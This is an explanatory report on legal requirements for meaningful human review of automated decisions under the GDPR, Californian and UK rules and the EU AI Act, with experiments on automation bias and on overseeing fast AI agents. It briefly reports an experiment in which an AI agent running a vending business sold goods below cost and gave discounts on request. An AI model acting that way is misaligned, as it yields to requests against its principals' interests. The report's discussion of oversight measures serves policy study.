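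Neither ruling led to a fine under Article 22, because the lawsuits were about access to information. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), did impose one in August 2026. It ordered Uber to pay €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. PPC Land calculates that this was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

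The AP found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that had received the drivers' complaint. The AP therefore did not have to judge the quality of any review. Its finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It does not cover permanent deactivations for fraud, for which Uber had described a two-person review. The fine thus adds little to the Court of Appeal's test for nominal reviewers.

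Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final decision by October 2026, when the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, published its notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

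### Three definitions of a sufficient reviewer

California has the most precise definition. In July 2025, its privacy agency approved regulations on technology that replaces, or "substantially" replaces, human decision-making. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to meet the duties attached to it. A tool falls outside these duties if a human reviewer meets three conditions, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the tool's output, review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

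As under Article 22, organisations have an incentive to involve a human in decisions. The National Law Review advises them that they can avoid the "burdensome compliance activities" with enough human involvement. An earlier draft of the regulations also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which would have included a lender that relies heavily on a credit score. The final version excludes that lender if its reviewer meets the three conditions.

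The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The corresponding rule for law enforcement, *Automated processing and significant decisions* (2018), has had the same wording since February 2026. The 2025 Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing the involvement to consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

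The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling* in March 2026. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO expects a person to be actively and genuinely involved before a decision takes effect and to have the authority to change it.

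Failing the British test has milder consequences than failing the European one. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026), describes the amended law as a "right of challenge with safeguards" rather than a prohibition with exceptions. Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In most other cases, a company may fully automate a decision if it informs people, lets them respond and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. Companies therefore have less reason to hire a nominal reviewer just to claim that a person was involved.

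Companies may nevertheless misjudge their own procedures. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but the ICO's impact assessment for the new guidance, ICO (2026), also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

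The Dutch AP still works with the original Article 22. Its guidance, published in July 2025 after a consultation on a draft called Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), has four parts, which cover the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm does not use, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises it. PPC Land adds that the draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted. The guidance is more detailed than the Californian definition, but it is not binding. (The EU's own data protection supervisor has also published a checklist on human intervention, which DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*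 (2026) recommends to companies.)

### A clerk with two minutes per file

Suppose a lender has a clerk review each recommended refusal. In one file, the clerk sees the application form, a score of 38 out of 100 and the recommendation "refuse", but not why the score is low. The clerk has two minutes per file, which means 240 files in an eight-hour day. The job description allows the clerk to reject the score.

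| | California | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to reject the score | Meets the condition on authority if the clerk can act on their own analysis | Needed, but not enough without genuine involvement | Needed, and the clerk must use it when warranted |
| No access to the reasons | A problem if the clerk cannot interpret the score without them | Suggests that the involvement is not genuine | Makes it hard to tell what the algorithm left out |
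| Two minutes per file | No minimum, but the clerk must analyse the score and other relevant information | No minimum, but the clerk must be actively involved | No minimum, but the clerk must consider all relevant factors |
| Probable result | Insufficient, though the lender has an argument | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| What follows | Duties to inform customers and, in general, let them opt out | Automation is usually lawful, with safeguards | Automation is unlawful unless an exception applies |

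The lender's best argument is under California law. It could train the clerk to understand that a score of 38 means a 12% risk of default, and then claim that the clerk knows how to interpret it. The quoted definition does not expressly require access to the reasons behind an output. The lender could add that an application form is short enough to read in two minutes. This argument would probably fail if the file contained bank statements or a letter from the applicant, because the clerk would not have time to analyse them.

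Giving this clerk more time with the same screen would not help much. If the score is low because a former flatmate missed a payment, the clerk can discover the mistake only by seeing that the missed payment affected the score and asking the applicant about it. For the same reason, it mattered in the Amsterdam case that Uber could give no examples of its team talking to a driver before making a final decision.

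### What an inspector can ask for

The GDPR does not specify what evidence proves that a human review was meaningful, but it lets data protection authorities demand any information they need, enter a company's premises and carry out audits. Each of the usual records is better at showing that a review was inadequate than at proving it was meaningful.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it fails to prove |
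|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | Who confirmed or rejected an output, and when | That the person read the file or had a reason for the decision |
| Review times | That a review was too short for the amount of material | That a longer review was attentive, since a file can stay open while the clerk does something else |
| Override rates | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the system | That they disagree in the right cases, or that a low rate means they are not checking |
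| Training records | That staff attended a course on the system and its errors | That they can recognise an error in a real file |
| Written authority to decide | That the reviewer may change the outcome | That the reviewer can do so without needing a manager's approval or missing a target |
| Written reasons for each decision | Which facts the reviewer mentioned | That the reviewer weighed them, especially if the wording comes from a template |

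As in the earlier loan example, an override rate means little unless the inspector knows how often the system is wrong. Extreme review times are more useful. If the log shows 240 decisions in a day, each on a 30-page file, the inspector can conclude, without knowing the system's accuracy, that nobody read the files.

The records are also more informative when combined. An inspector could pick 50 refusals, compare the time spent on each with the length of its file, and ask the clerks to explain some of the decisions from the material on their screens. The inspector could then look for cases where new information from an applicant changed the result. If there were none among thousands of files, the company would have trouble showing that its reviewers considered anything beyond the score. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for this kind of evidence from Uber and did not find it.

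Such checks will become harder as systems take over more steps. The law firm Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* predicts that reviewers will struggle to oversee an entire decision process run by autonomous AI agents, and that companies will struggle to produce evidence of meaningful intervention. For example, a clerk who approves an agent's final recommendation may not know which documents the agent ignored.

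Here a public authority does the checking, and the company neither chooses nor pays it. The authority would score 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale, one point higher than the private auditors in New York and under the Digital Services Act. But the law requires no routine audit, so most companies will never meet an inspector. PPC Land cites figures showing that the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of data protection cases between 2018 and 2023. The investigation of Uber began with a complaint by French drivers in 2020 and took six years to produce a fine. People can complain only if they know their rights, and nearly two in five Dutch residents surveyed by the AP did not know they had a right to human intervention.

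### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, it would also make clear that a company can rely on automation alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would weaken the argument that automation is not "necessary" for a contract when an employee could do the job.

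The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would make full automation easier to justify, so lenders would have less reason to employ human reviewers, whether nominal or real. Disputes about what counts as human involvement would continue, because the rule would still apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

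The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, began revising the package with its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the Council's first compromise dropped the change to Article 22. The Council set out its intended amendments in June, and the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) does not list Article 22 among the main ones. The deletion may not be final, because the same draft had also dropped a new definition of personal data, according to EDRi, and NautaDutilh found a version of that definition in the June text.

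The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position on the GDPR changes when NautaDutilh reviewed the package, and it must negotiate a final text with the Council. Until the amendments take effect, the existing Article 22 still applies, as interpreted by the courts.

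## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the AI Act, because it does not change the system's purpose. By contrast, a company can remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR by involving a human.

Article 14 lists what the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition updated to July 2026, has the same wording as the original law, so the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties did not change the article.

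Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring tool that helps illustrate Article 14. Applicants record video interview answers. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores.

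Suppose a software firm sells such a tool to a hotel chain, which receives 600 applications for reception jobs and can interview 30 people. The tool ranks all 600 by score. The software firm is the provider, the hotel chain is the deployer, and one of the chain's recruiters is the overseer.

### Aim, proportionality and two kinds of measure

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a hiring tool, the main risk is discrimination. A tool that picks mediocre receptionists but treats all applicants fairly creates a commercial problem for the hotel using it, which is outside the article's aim. The aim also covers risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone who scores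 below 60 points without watching any of the recorded interviews.

Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that sends rejection emails by itself therefore needs stronger measures than one that only sorts applications, though the article gives no scale for deciding how much stronger.

The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software firm could build in a warning about poor audio and specify that a recruiter at the hotel must watch every recording that has this warning. The firm has to decide on these measures before it puts the tool on the market, when it may know little about the hotel's staff or how many people will apply.

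### The five abilities in a hiring tool

The provider must supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table below shows one way to put these abilities into practice. Article 14 specifies only the first column. The software firm and the hotel chain decide the rest, apart from general duties to keep logs.

| Ability | Feature built by the software firm | Procedure at the hotel chain | Record |
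|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning when a transcript is unreliable | A recruiter watches every recording with a warning | Each warning and what the recruiter did about it |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A practice mode with deliberately wrong scores | Recruiters take a practice test before they start and twice a year | How many wrong scores each recruiter noticed |
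| Interpret the output correctly | Plain-language reasons beside each score | The recruiter compares the reasons with the recording | The reasons on the screen at the time |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Controls for hiding the ranking or moving an applicant | Recruiters may change a rank without a manager's approval | The original rank, the final decision and the reason |
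| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop button that also holds back unsent emails | Named staff may stop the tool, and recruiters then work by hand | The time, the reason and the applications affected |

Even the first feature leaves the software firm an important choice. A common measure of a transcript's quality is its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

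If an applicant speaks 400 words and the transcript has 60 wrong words, 30 missing and 10 added, the word error rate is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. The firm must choose the rate that triggers a warning. Suppose 30 of the 600 applicants have a rate above 25% and 90 have a rate above 15%. At ten minutes per recording, the recruiter needs five hours to review the flagged recordings if the threshold is 25%, and 15 hours if it is 15%. The law requires that the recruiter be able to detect anomalies, but the firm sets the threshold and the hotel decides how much time is available for review.

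Some problems can't be seen in a single application. For example, if the tool scores non-native speakers ten points too low, each score may still look plausible. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a technician, who compares scores across groups, and a compliance officer, who judges whether a reported difference is a fairness problem. Article 14 requires neither role, so the hotel could rely on the recruiter alone.

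The third ability, interpreting the system's output correctly, is hard to provide because scores can be misread. A recruiter might read a score of 72 as a 72% chance that the applicant will do well in the job, or as a better result than 72% of earlier applicants, and both readings could be wrong. The firm has to make the correct reading possible. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that the firm does not have to supply an explanation that no current method can produce.

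The power to override is the most definite of the five, because it must exist "in any particular situation". When a tool ranks applicants, though, this power may do little for the people who need it most. The recruiter will look at the top 30 applicants and perhaps a few more. An applicant wrongly ranked 412th can benefit only if someone opens the file, which Article 14 does not require.

When someone stops the system, it must halt in a "safe state", which the firm has to define. If a hotel's hiring tool stops after scoring 300 of 600 applicants, the hotel cannot fairly compare those with scores to those without. A safer design would withhold all the scores until a recruiter restarts the tool or takes over.

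The overseer also has to know when and how to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An automatic system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with too little information and training struggled to override it. This contributed to two fatal crashes.

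### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The hotel chain must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could well include enough time, but the article does not mention time. The chain is otherwise free to organise its staff and resources, so it decides how many files a recruiter handles in a day and whether bonuses depend on speed.

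An overseer can have authority in name only. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A recruiter would be in a similar position if every override needed approval from a manager who wanted to fill the posts quickly.

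The hotel must also monitor the tool as the instructions describe. If the hotel has reason to think that using the tool as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool, although Article 26 sets no waiting period like New York's ten business days. Before using the tool on its own employees, it must inform them and their representatives.

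The hotel has to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. If it deletes them at six months, an applicant who first suspects discrimination in the eighth month may find the log gone. The hotel would then have to argue that six months was appropriate for hiring, where disputes can easily last longer.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU looked at how strongly the final decision depended on the credit score. If a hotel always interviews the 30 applicants its hiring tool ranks highest, that dependence is very strong, even if the recruiter has excellent training and can override the tool.

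### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such cameras and they match a visitor to a list of banned fans. If only one of two guards confirms the match, the stadium may not turn the visitor away because of it.

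This rule sets the number of reviewers, requires them to work separately, and makes clear what happens if they disagree. But it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception can therefore remove the second reviewer where a mistake would do the most harm, since a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

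Article 26 provides some protection in its place. Police who use a system to identify people in recorded footage may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they usually need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours.

### The Spanish guideline and the European checklist

Two public bodies have written more detailed procedures for human oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph to providers and deployers, using an insulin pump and a system that awards social aid as examples. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has about 40 items for EU institutions that automate decisions, with or without AI. It is not intended as an interpretation of Article 14.

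Neither document is binding. AESIA offers its guideline as support until harmonised standards are ready, and the EDPS says its checklist is not a formal compliance tool. The European Commission plans to issue its own guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

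| Subject | Articles 14 and 26 | AESIA | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each decision | Required only for remote biometric identification | Usually recommended for high-risk uses | More than one independent reviewer for decisions with legal or other serious effects |
| Tests of overseers | None | Deliberate errors, in test environments only | Deliberate anomalies at regular intervals, if they do not harm people or disrupt the operators' work |
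| Workload | "Necessary support" | No limit | A maximum for each shift, with no figure given |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | Immediate deactivation, with a plan for keeping the service running | Authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal |
| Records | Logs for at least six months | The system's action and the person's final action | All overrides, plus regular checks of a sample of logs, such as 10% |
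| Audit | None specified | A self-assessment questionnaire | Internal audits and an independent third-party audit that covers the operators |

AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. It advises against letting the system act first and correcting it later, because some harm is hard to reverse. For the hotel, this would mean reviewing all 600 applications, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes each. AESIA's guideline would not prevent the hotel from giving one recruiter only two days to do it.

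The workload limit that the EDPS recommends would help with this. If the hotel set a maximum of 30 recordings a day, one recruiter would need 20 working days, and the hotel would have to accept the delay or assign more people. The EDPS also recommends that operators do nothing else while overseeing a system and rest after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. These conditions go well beyond Article 26 and probably matter more than adding another explanation to the screen.

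AESIA and the EDPS differ on where to test overseers. AESIA wants the provider to build a "forced error" mode that works only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could cause a real one. In its example, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, and the official must notice the mistake, mark it and enter the right amount. The EDPS does not restrict such exercises to a test environment, and it recommends recording how accurately and quickly operators respond.

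AESIA's method is safer, since a false score of 95 in the live ranking could deprive a real applicant of an interview. But recruiters who know they are being tested may be more attentive than usual. The hotel could reduce both problems by adding a few invented applicants to the live queue and removing them before it invites anyone.

AESIA also lists 32 documents that can help a company prepare its technical documentation. The provider writes 20, the deployer writes 11, and they share one. Three-quarters of the documents concern the Act's other requirements, such as risk management and data governance. The only document on the forced-error mode is a manual describing how it works. Under the guideline, deployers should analyse how people respond to the planted errors, but the list includes no document for the results. A company could therefore have all 32 documents without evidence that any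 recruiter had noticed a wrong score.

The EDPS emphasises results more. It suggests that organisations track the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and report them to management. It also warns that a system that often needs human correction is badly designed and should not be used until its developers fix it. If recruiters had to correct a third of the hotel's rankings, the EDPS would see a reason to withdraw the tool, even though the recruiters were doing their job well.

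### Proving that an overseer was "aware"

The second ability in Article 14, to "remain aware" of automation bias, is a state of mind, so an inspector cannot observe it in a recruiter the way they can check whether a stop button works. Langer and colleagues use this requirement as an example of why ordinary compliance testing does not suit human oversight.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why it names only that bias. The European Parliament referred to experiments on people who trust AI more than their own judgement, but the preamble to the final law does not mention those experiments.

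The easiest way to comply would be an on-screen line reminding recruiters that people tend to rely too much on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely a requirement to give such a reminder. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so providers must take measures that actually reduce over-reliance. Their argument fits the article's purpose better than its wording, which requires only that the provider "enable" awareness, so a provider could defend the one-line reminder with some chance of success.

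Proving a breach would be difficult on either reading. A single decision would not prove one, because a recruiter who leaves an applicant in 412th place may have watched the recording and agreed with the tool. An authority would have to examine many decisions or re-create the hotel's process as an experiment, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too slow and expensive. They think courts will rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to recruiters and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

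Experts would also need to know the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which a provider promises that its tool will meet the four-fifths rule, but three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview, an impact ratio of 0.75. The employer may still judge the selection fair after considering the individual applicants. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the recruiter accepts the tool's list, an expert may be unable to tell good judgement from automation bias.

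Recruiters can also trust a tool too little. A provider worried about Article 14 could design its tool to display warnings that its scores may be wrong, so that recruiters override more of them. Some would then discard accurate scores and rely on their own prejudices instead. Article 14 does not mention this tendency to distrust algorithms, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in charge.

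Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The most rigorous version would require testing each oversight arrangement, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost. A cheaper version would be a checklist, verified by psychologists, of causes of bias and remedies for it. Either version would let an authority reject a one-line reminder about bias if research showed that it did not work. Where the research is unsettled, as much of it still is, companies would have little more guidance than they have now.

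### When each side leaves the work to the other

The Act's explicit duty on automation bias falls on the provider, but the provider controls only some causes of that bias. When a hotel's recruiters use an AI system, for example, the software firm that provides it designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the hotel controls the recruiters' workload, training and working environment, and whether anyone holds them accountable for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the hotel shares the duty, because the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 should include whatever a recruiter needs to resist automation bias. This interpretation is sensible, but no court has confirmed it.

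Some deployers seem to expect the provider to do everything. A consultant writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeatedly finds gaps in deployers' evidence for Article 26 and traces them to the belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". The belief is understandable, since the provider has the longer list of duties. However, this account is based on one person's experience with clients, not a survey.

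*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act has a gap because it requires providers to specify oversight measures but does not require deployers to carry them out. This seems too strong. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording implies that deployers will implement the measures.

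The more serious problem is that the hotel's duty is only as precise as the software firm's instructions. If the firm tells the hotel to "watch every recording with a warning before rejecting the applicant", the hotel breaks the law by skipping one, but almost any practice would satisfy an instruction to "ensure appropriate human review". The firm has a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer instruction, because strict instructions make its tool more expensive to use.

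A provider can also try to avoid Article 14. Some systems with a listed use are exempt from the high-risk rules if the provider's own assessment finds no significant risk. One exemption covers tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on these tools too, and propose that providers check for safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption. The exemption would probably not help the software firm, because systems that profile people do not qualify, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes.

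Gaube and colleagues' framework offers a practical way to address divided responsibility. The organisation first describes the task, the AI system, its users and the organisational setting. It then names the overseers at each level and sets out what they monitor, how they assess risks, how they make decisions and what actions they can take. In the hiring example, the recruiter can ignore a score, while the technician and the compliance officer can stop the scoring module. Filling in the template for this example showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

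The framework also helps identify where oversight failed. For the applicant ranked 412th, the hotel would ask whether the recruiter's screen showed the high word error rate, and whether the recruiter noticed it and understood that it made the score unreliable. It would then ask whether the recruiter had the authority, skill and time to act. The software firm is mostly responsible for faults in what the screen shows, while the hotel is responsible for giving the recruiter enough time.

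The completed template leaves the hardest decisions open. It lists the large number of applicants and the limited time for review as risks, but does not set how many minutes a recruiter should have. It instructs overseers to intervene according to their training, duties and discretion, but sets no word error rate at which they must ignore the score. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and co-authors who knew each field filled it in. These trials are good evidence that experts can use the template to find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether the resulting oversight prevents harm.

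### AI agents that act too quickly to follow

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. If the software firm replaced its ranking tool with an agent that questions applicants by email, books interviews and rejects everyone else, the agent would be a high-risk system because it is used in hiring. Even a general-purpose agent could fall under Article 14. According to Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat such an agent as high-risk unless its documentation consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses.

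Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the abilities Article 14 lists for human overseers assume that people can understand a system's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse it. If a hotel's AI recruitment agent handles 600 applicants an hour and takes five actions for each, the recruiter overseeing it would have to follow 50 actions a minute. If the recruiter presses the stop button after half an hour, the agent will already have taken 1,500 actions. It may have rejected good applicants and given their interview slots to others, so there may be no "safe state" to return to. An automatic shutdown would be faster, but the firm would have to anticipate the events that should trigger it.

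A sequence of actions can also go wrong even if no single action looks alarming. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and after a month the business had lost money. In a later version, a second AI agent acted as Claude's chief executive. Results improved in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Agents have since become far more capable, so people have longer and more complicated sequences to check.

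The software firm may not understand the agent well enough to help. If it builds the agent on another company's model, it depends on that company for information about how the model behaves. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's disclosure rules for model developers too general to support close oversight.

Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact. They suggest limiting what the system can do before anyone uses it. The hotel's agent might be allowed to read applications and draft emails, but not to send a rejection until a recruiter approves it. Baum and Laux call this kind of approval step a gate, and here it would apply only to actions that are hard to undo. The recruiter could still approve all 570 waiting drafts with one click, so the gate would need a workload limit like the one the EDPS recommends.

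Gardhouse and colleagues point out that such oversight is expensive and can defeat the purpose of using an agent. A provider might therefore argue that some of the five abilities are not "appropriate and proportionate" for a fast autonomous system. Even if that is right, the provider must still meet the basic duty in the first paragraph to build a system that people can effectively oversee, because the qualification applies only to the list of abilities. If the software firm cannot do that for an agent that rejects applicants by itself, Article 14 is better read as requiring the firm to sell an agent that does less.

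## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

Laws on human oversight assume that people with the right powers will notice when a system is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) found little support for this assumption in the available research. Results from later experiments are more mixed and depend a lot on what reviewers see on the screen.

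### Green's review of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents on how people should use or oversee government algorithms: 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. He sorted them by what the human is supposed to do.

| Approach | Documents | Assumption | Evidence in Green's review |
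|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does | 20 | A person's involvement protects people from the system's errors | Nominal involvement can satisfy the wording, and officials already make the final decision in most high-stakes uses |
| Rely on the official's discretion, as Canada's directive does | 14 | Officials will override bad advice and follow good advice | People often do the reverse |
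| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Reviewers decide well if they can disagree, understand the system and weigh all the information | Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training |

In real use, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrode a risk-scoring tool and detained defendants it had recommended for release. Particular detentions are hard to prove mistaken, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if free. But judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is clearer evidence that their discretion added bias.

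Green also thinks it is odd that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their officials, and then ask the same officials to check its predictions. If the check fails, the official gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

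Green proposes that agencies prove oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. It would then test how people use the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory, where tests are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would do the job. The agency could use the algorithm to assist officials only if the tests showed that people could oversee it and that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. Walter (2023) applied a similar rule to the draft AI Act, arguing that lawmakers should rely on human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

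This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that controls the system and can run the tests, which seems right. However, Green lets the meaning of "improve" depend on context, so an agency would still have to decide how many errors its officials need to catch. Not all the evidence in the review was negative, since child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

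### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has since tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

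The applicants were 528 members of the public. They had earlier added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the applicant they chose had repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

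Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias about nationality.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, these overseers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The AI's bias toward men still affected the outcome. A company that logged the overseers' decisions might nonetheless have concluded that oversight was working well, because they rejected the AI's advice so often. Most of the professionals would also have earned more money by following either AI every time than they did by making their own choices.

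The 13 professionals who took part in follow-up interviews said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The experiment simplified hiring. The professionals knew only six facts about each applicant, received no feedback on their choices, and were hiring people to add numbers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a warning than against oversight by trained recruiters who have each applicant's full file.

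### Clinicians reading scans

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, clinicians who checked an AI's readings of knee scans did much better, although the best-known figure suggests otherwise. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI help, so *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the experiment as an example of Article 14 failing in practice.

Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans once with the AI's diagnosis and once without it, 14 days apart. The order of the two rounds was random. This crossover design compares each clinician with themselves, so differences in skill between groups cannot distort the result.

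The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. They made 290 errors in 8,000 assisted readings. Of these, 132 (45.5%) were attributed to automation bias because the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. In another 833 readings, the AI's correct diagnosis led the clinician to correct a mistake made without it.

The 45.5% is thus a share of a small number of errors and doesn't measure how often the clinicians caught the AI's mistakes. Calculations from the published results show that the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings and that clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in 67% of those, compared with 77% when they read the same scans alone. Wrong advice therefore made the clinicians less accurate, but they resisted most of it. Clinicians working with the AI were also more accurate than either the clinicians alone or the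 AI alone (about 91%). Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and consider it the most demanding form of effective oversight, beyond taking over when a system fails or detecting its errors.

Even the count of 132 may be a little high, because clinicians evidently read some scans differently the second time. In about 60 readings, clinicians who had been wrong without the AI gave the right diagnosis with it, even though its advice was wrong.

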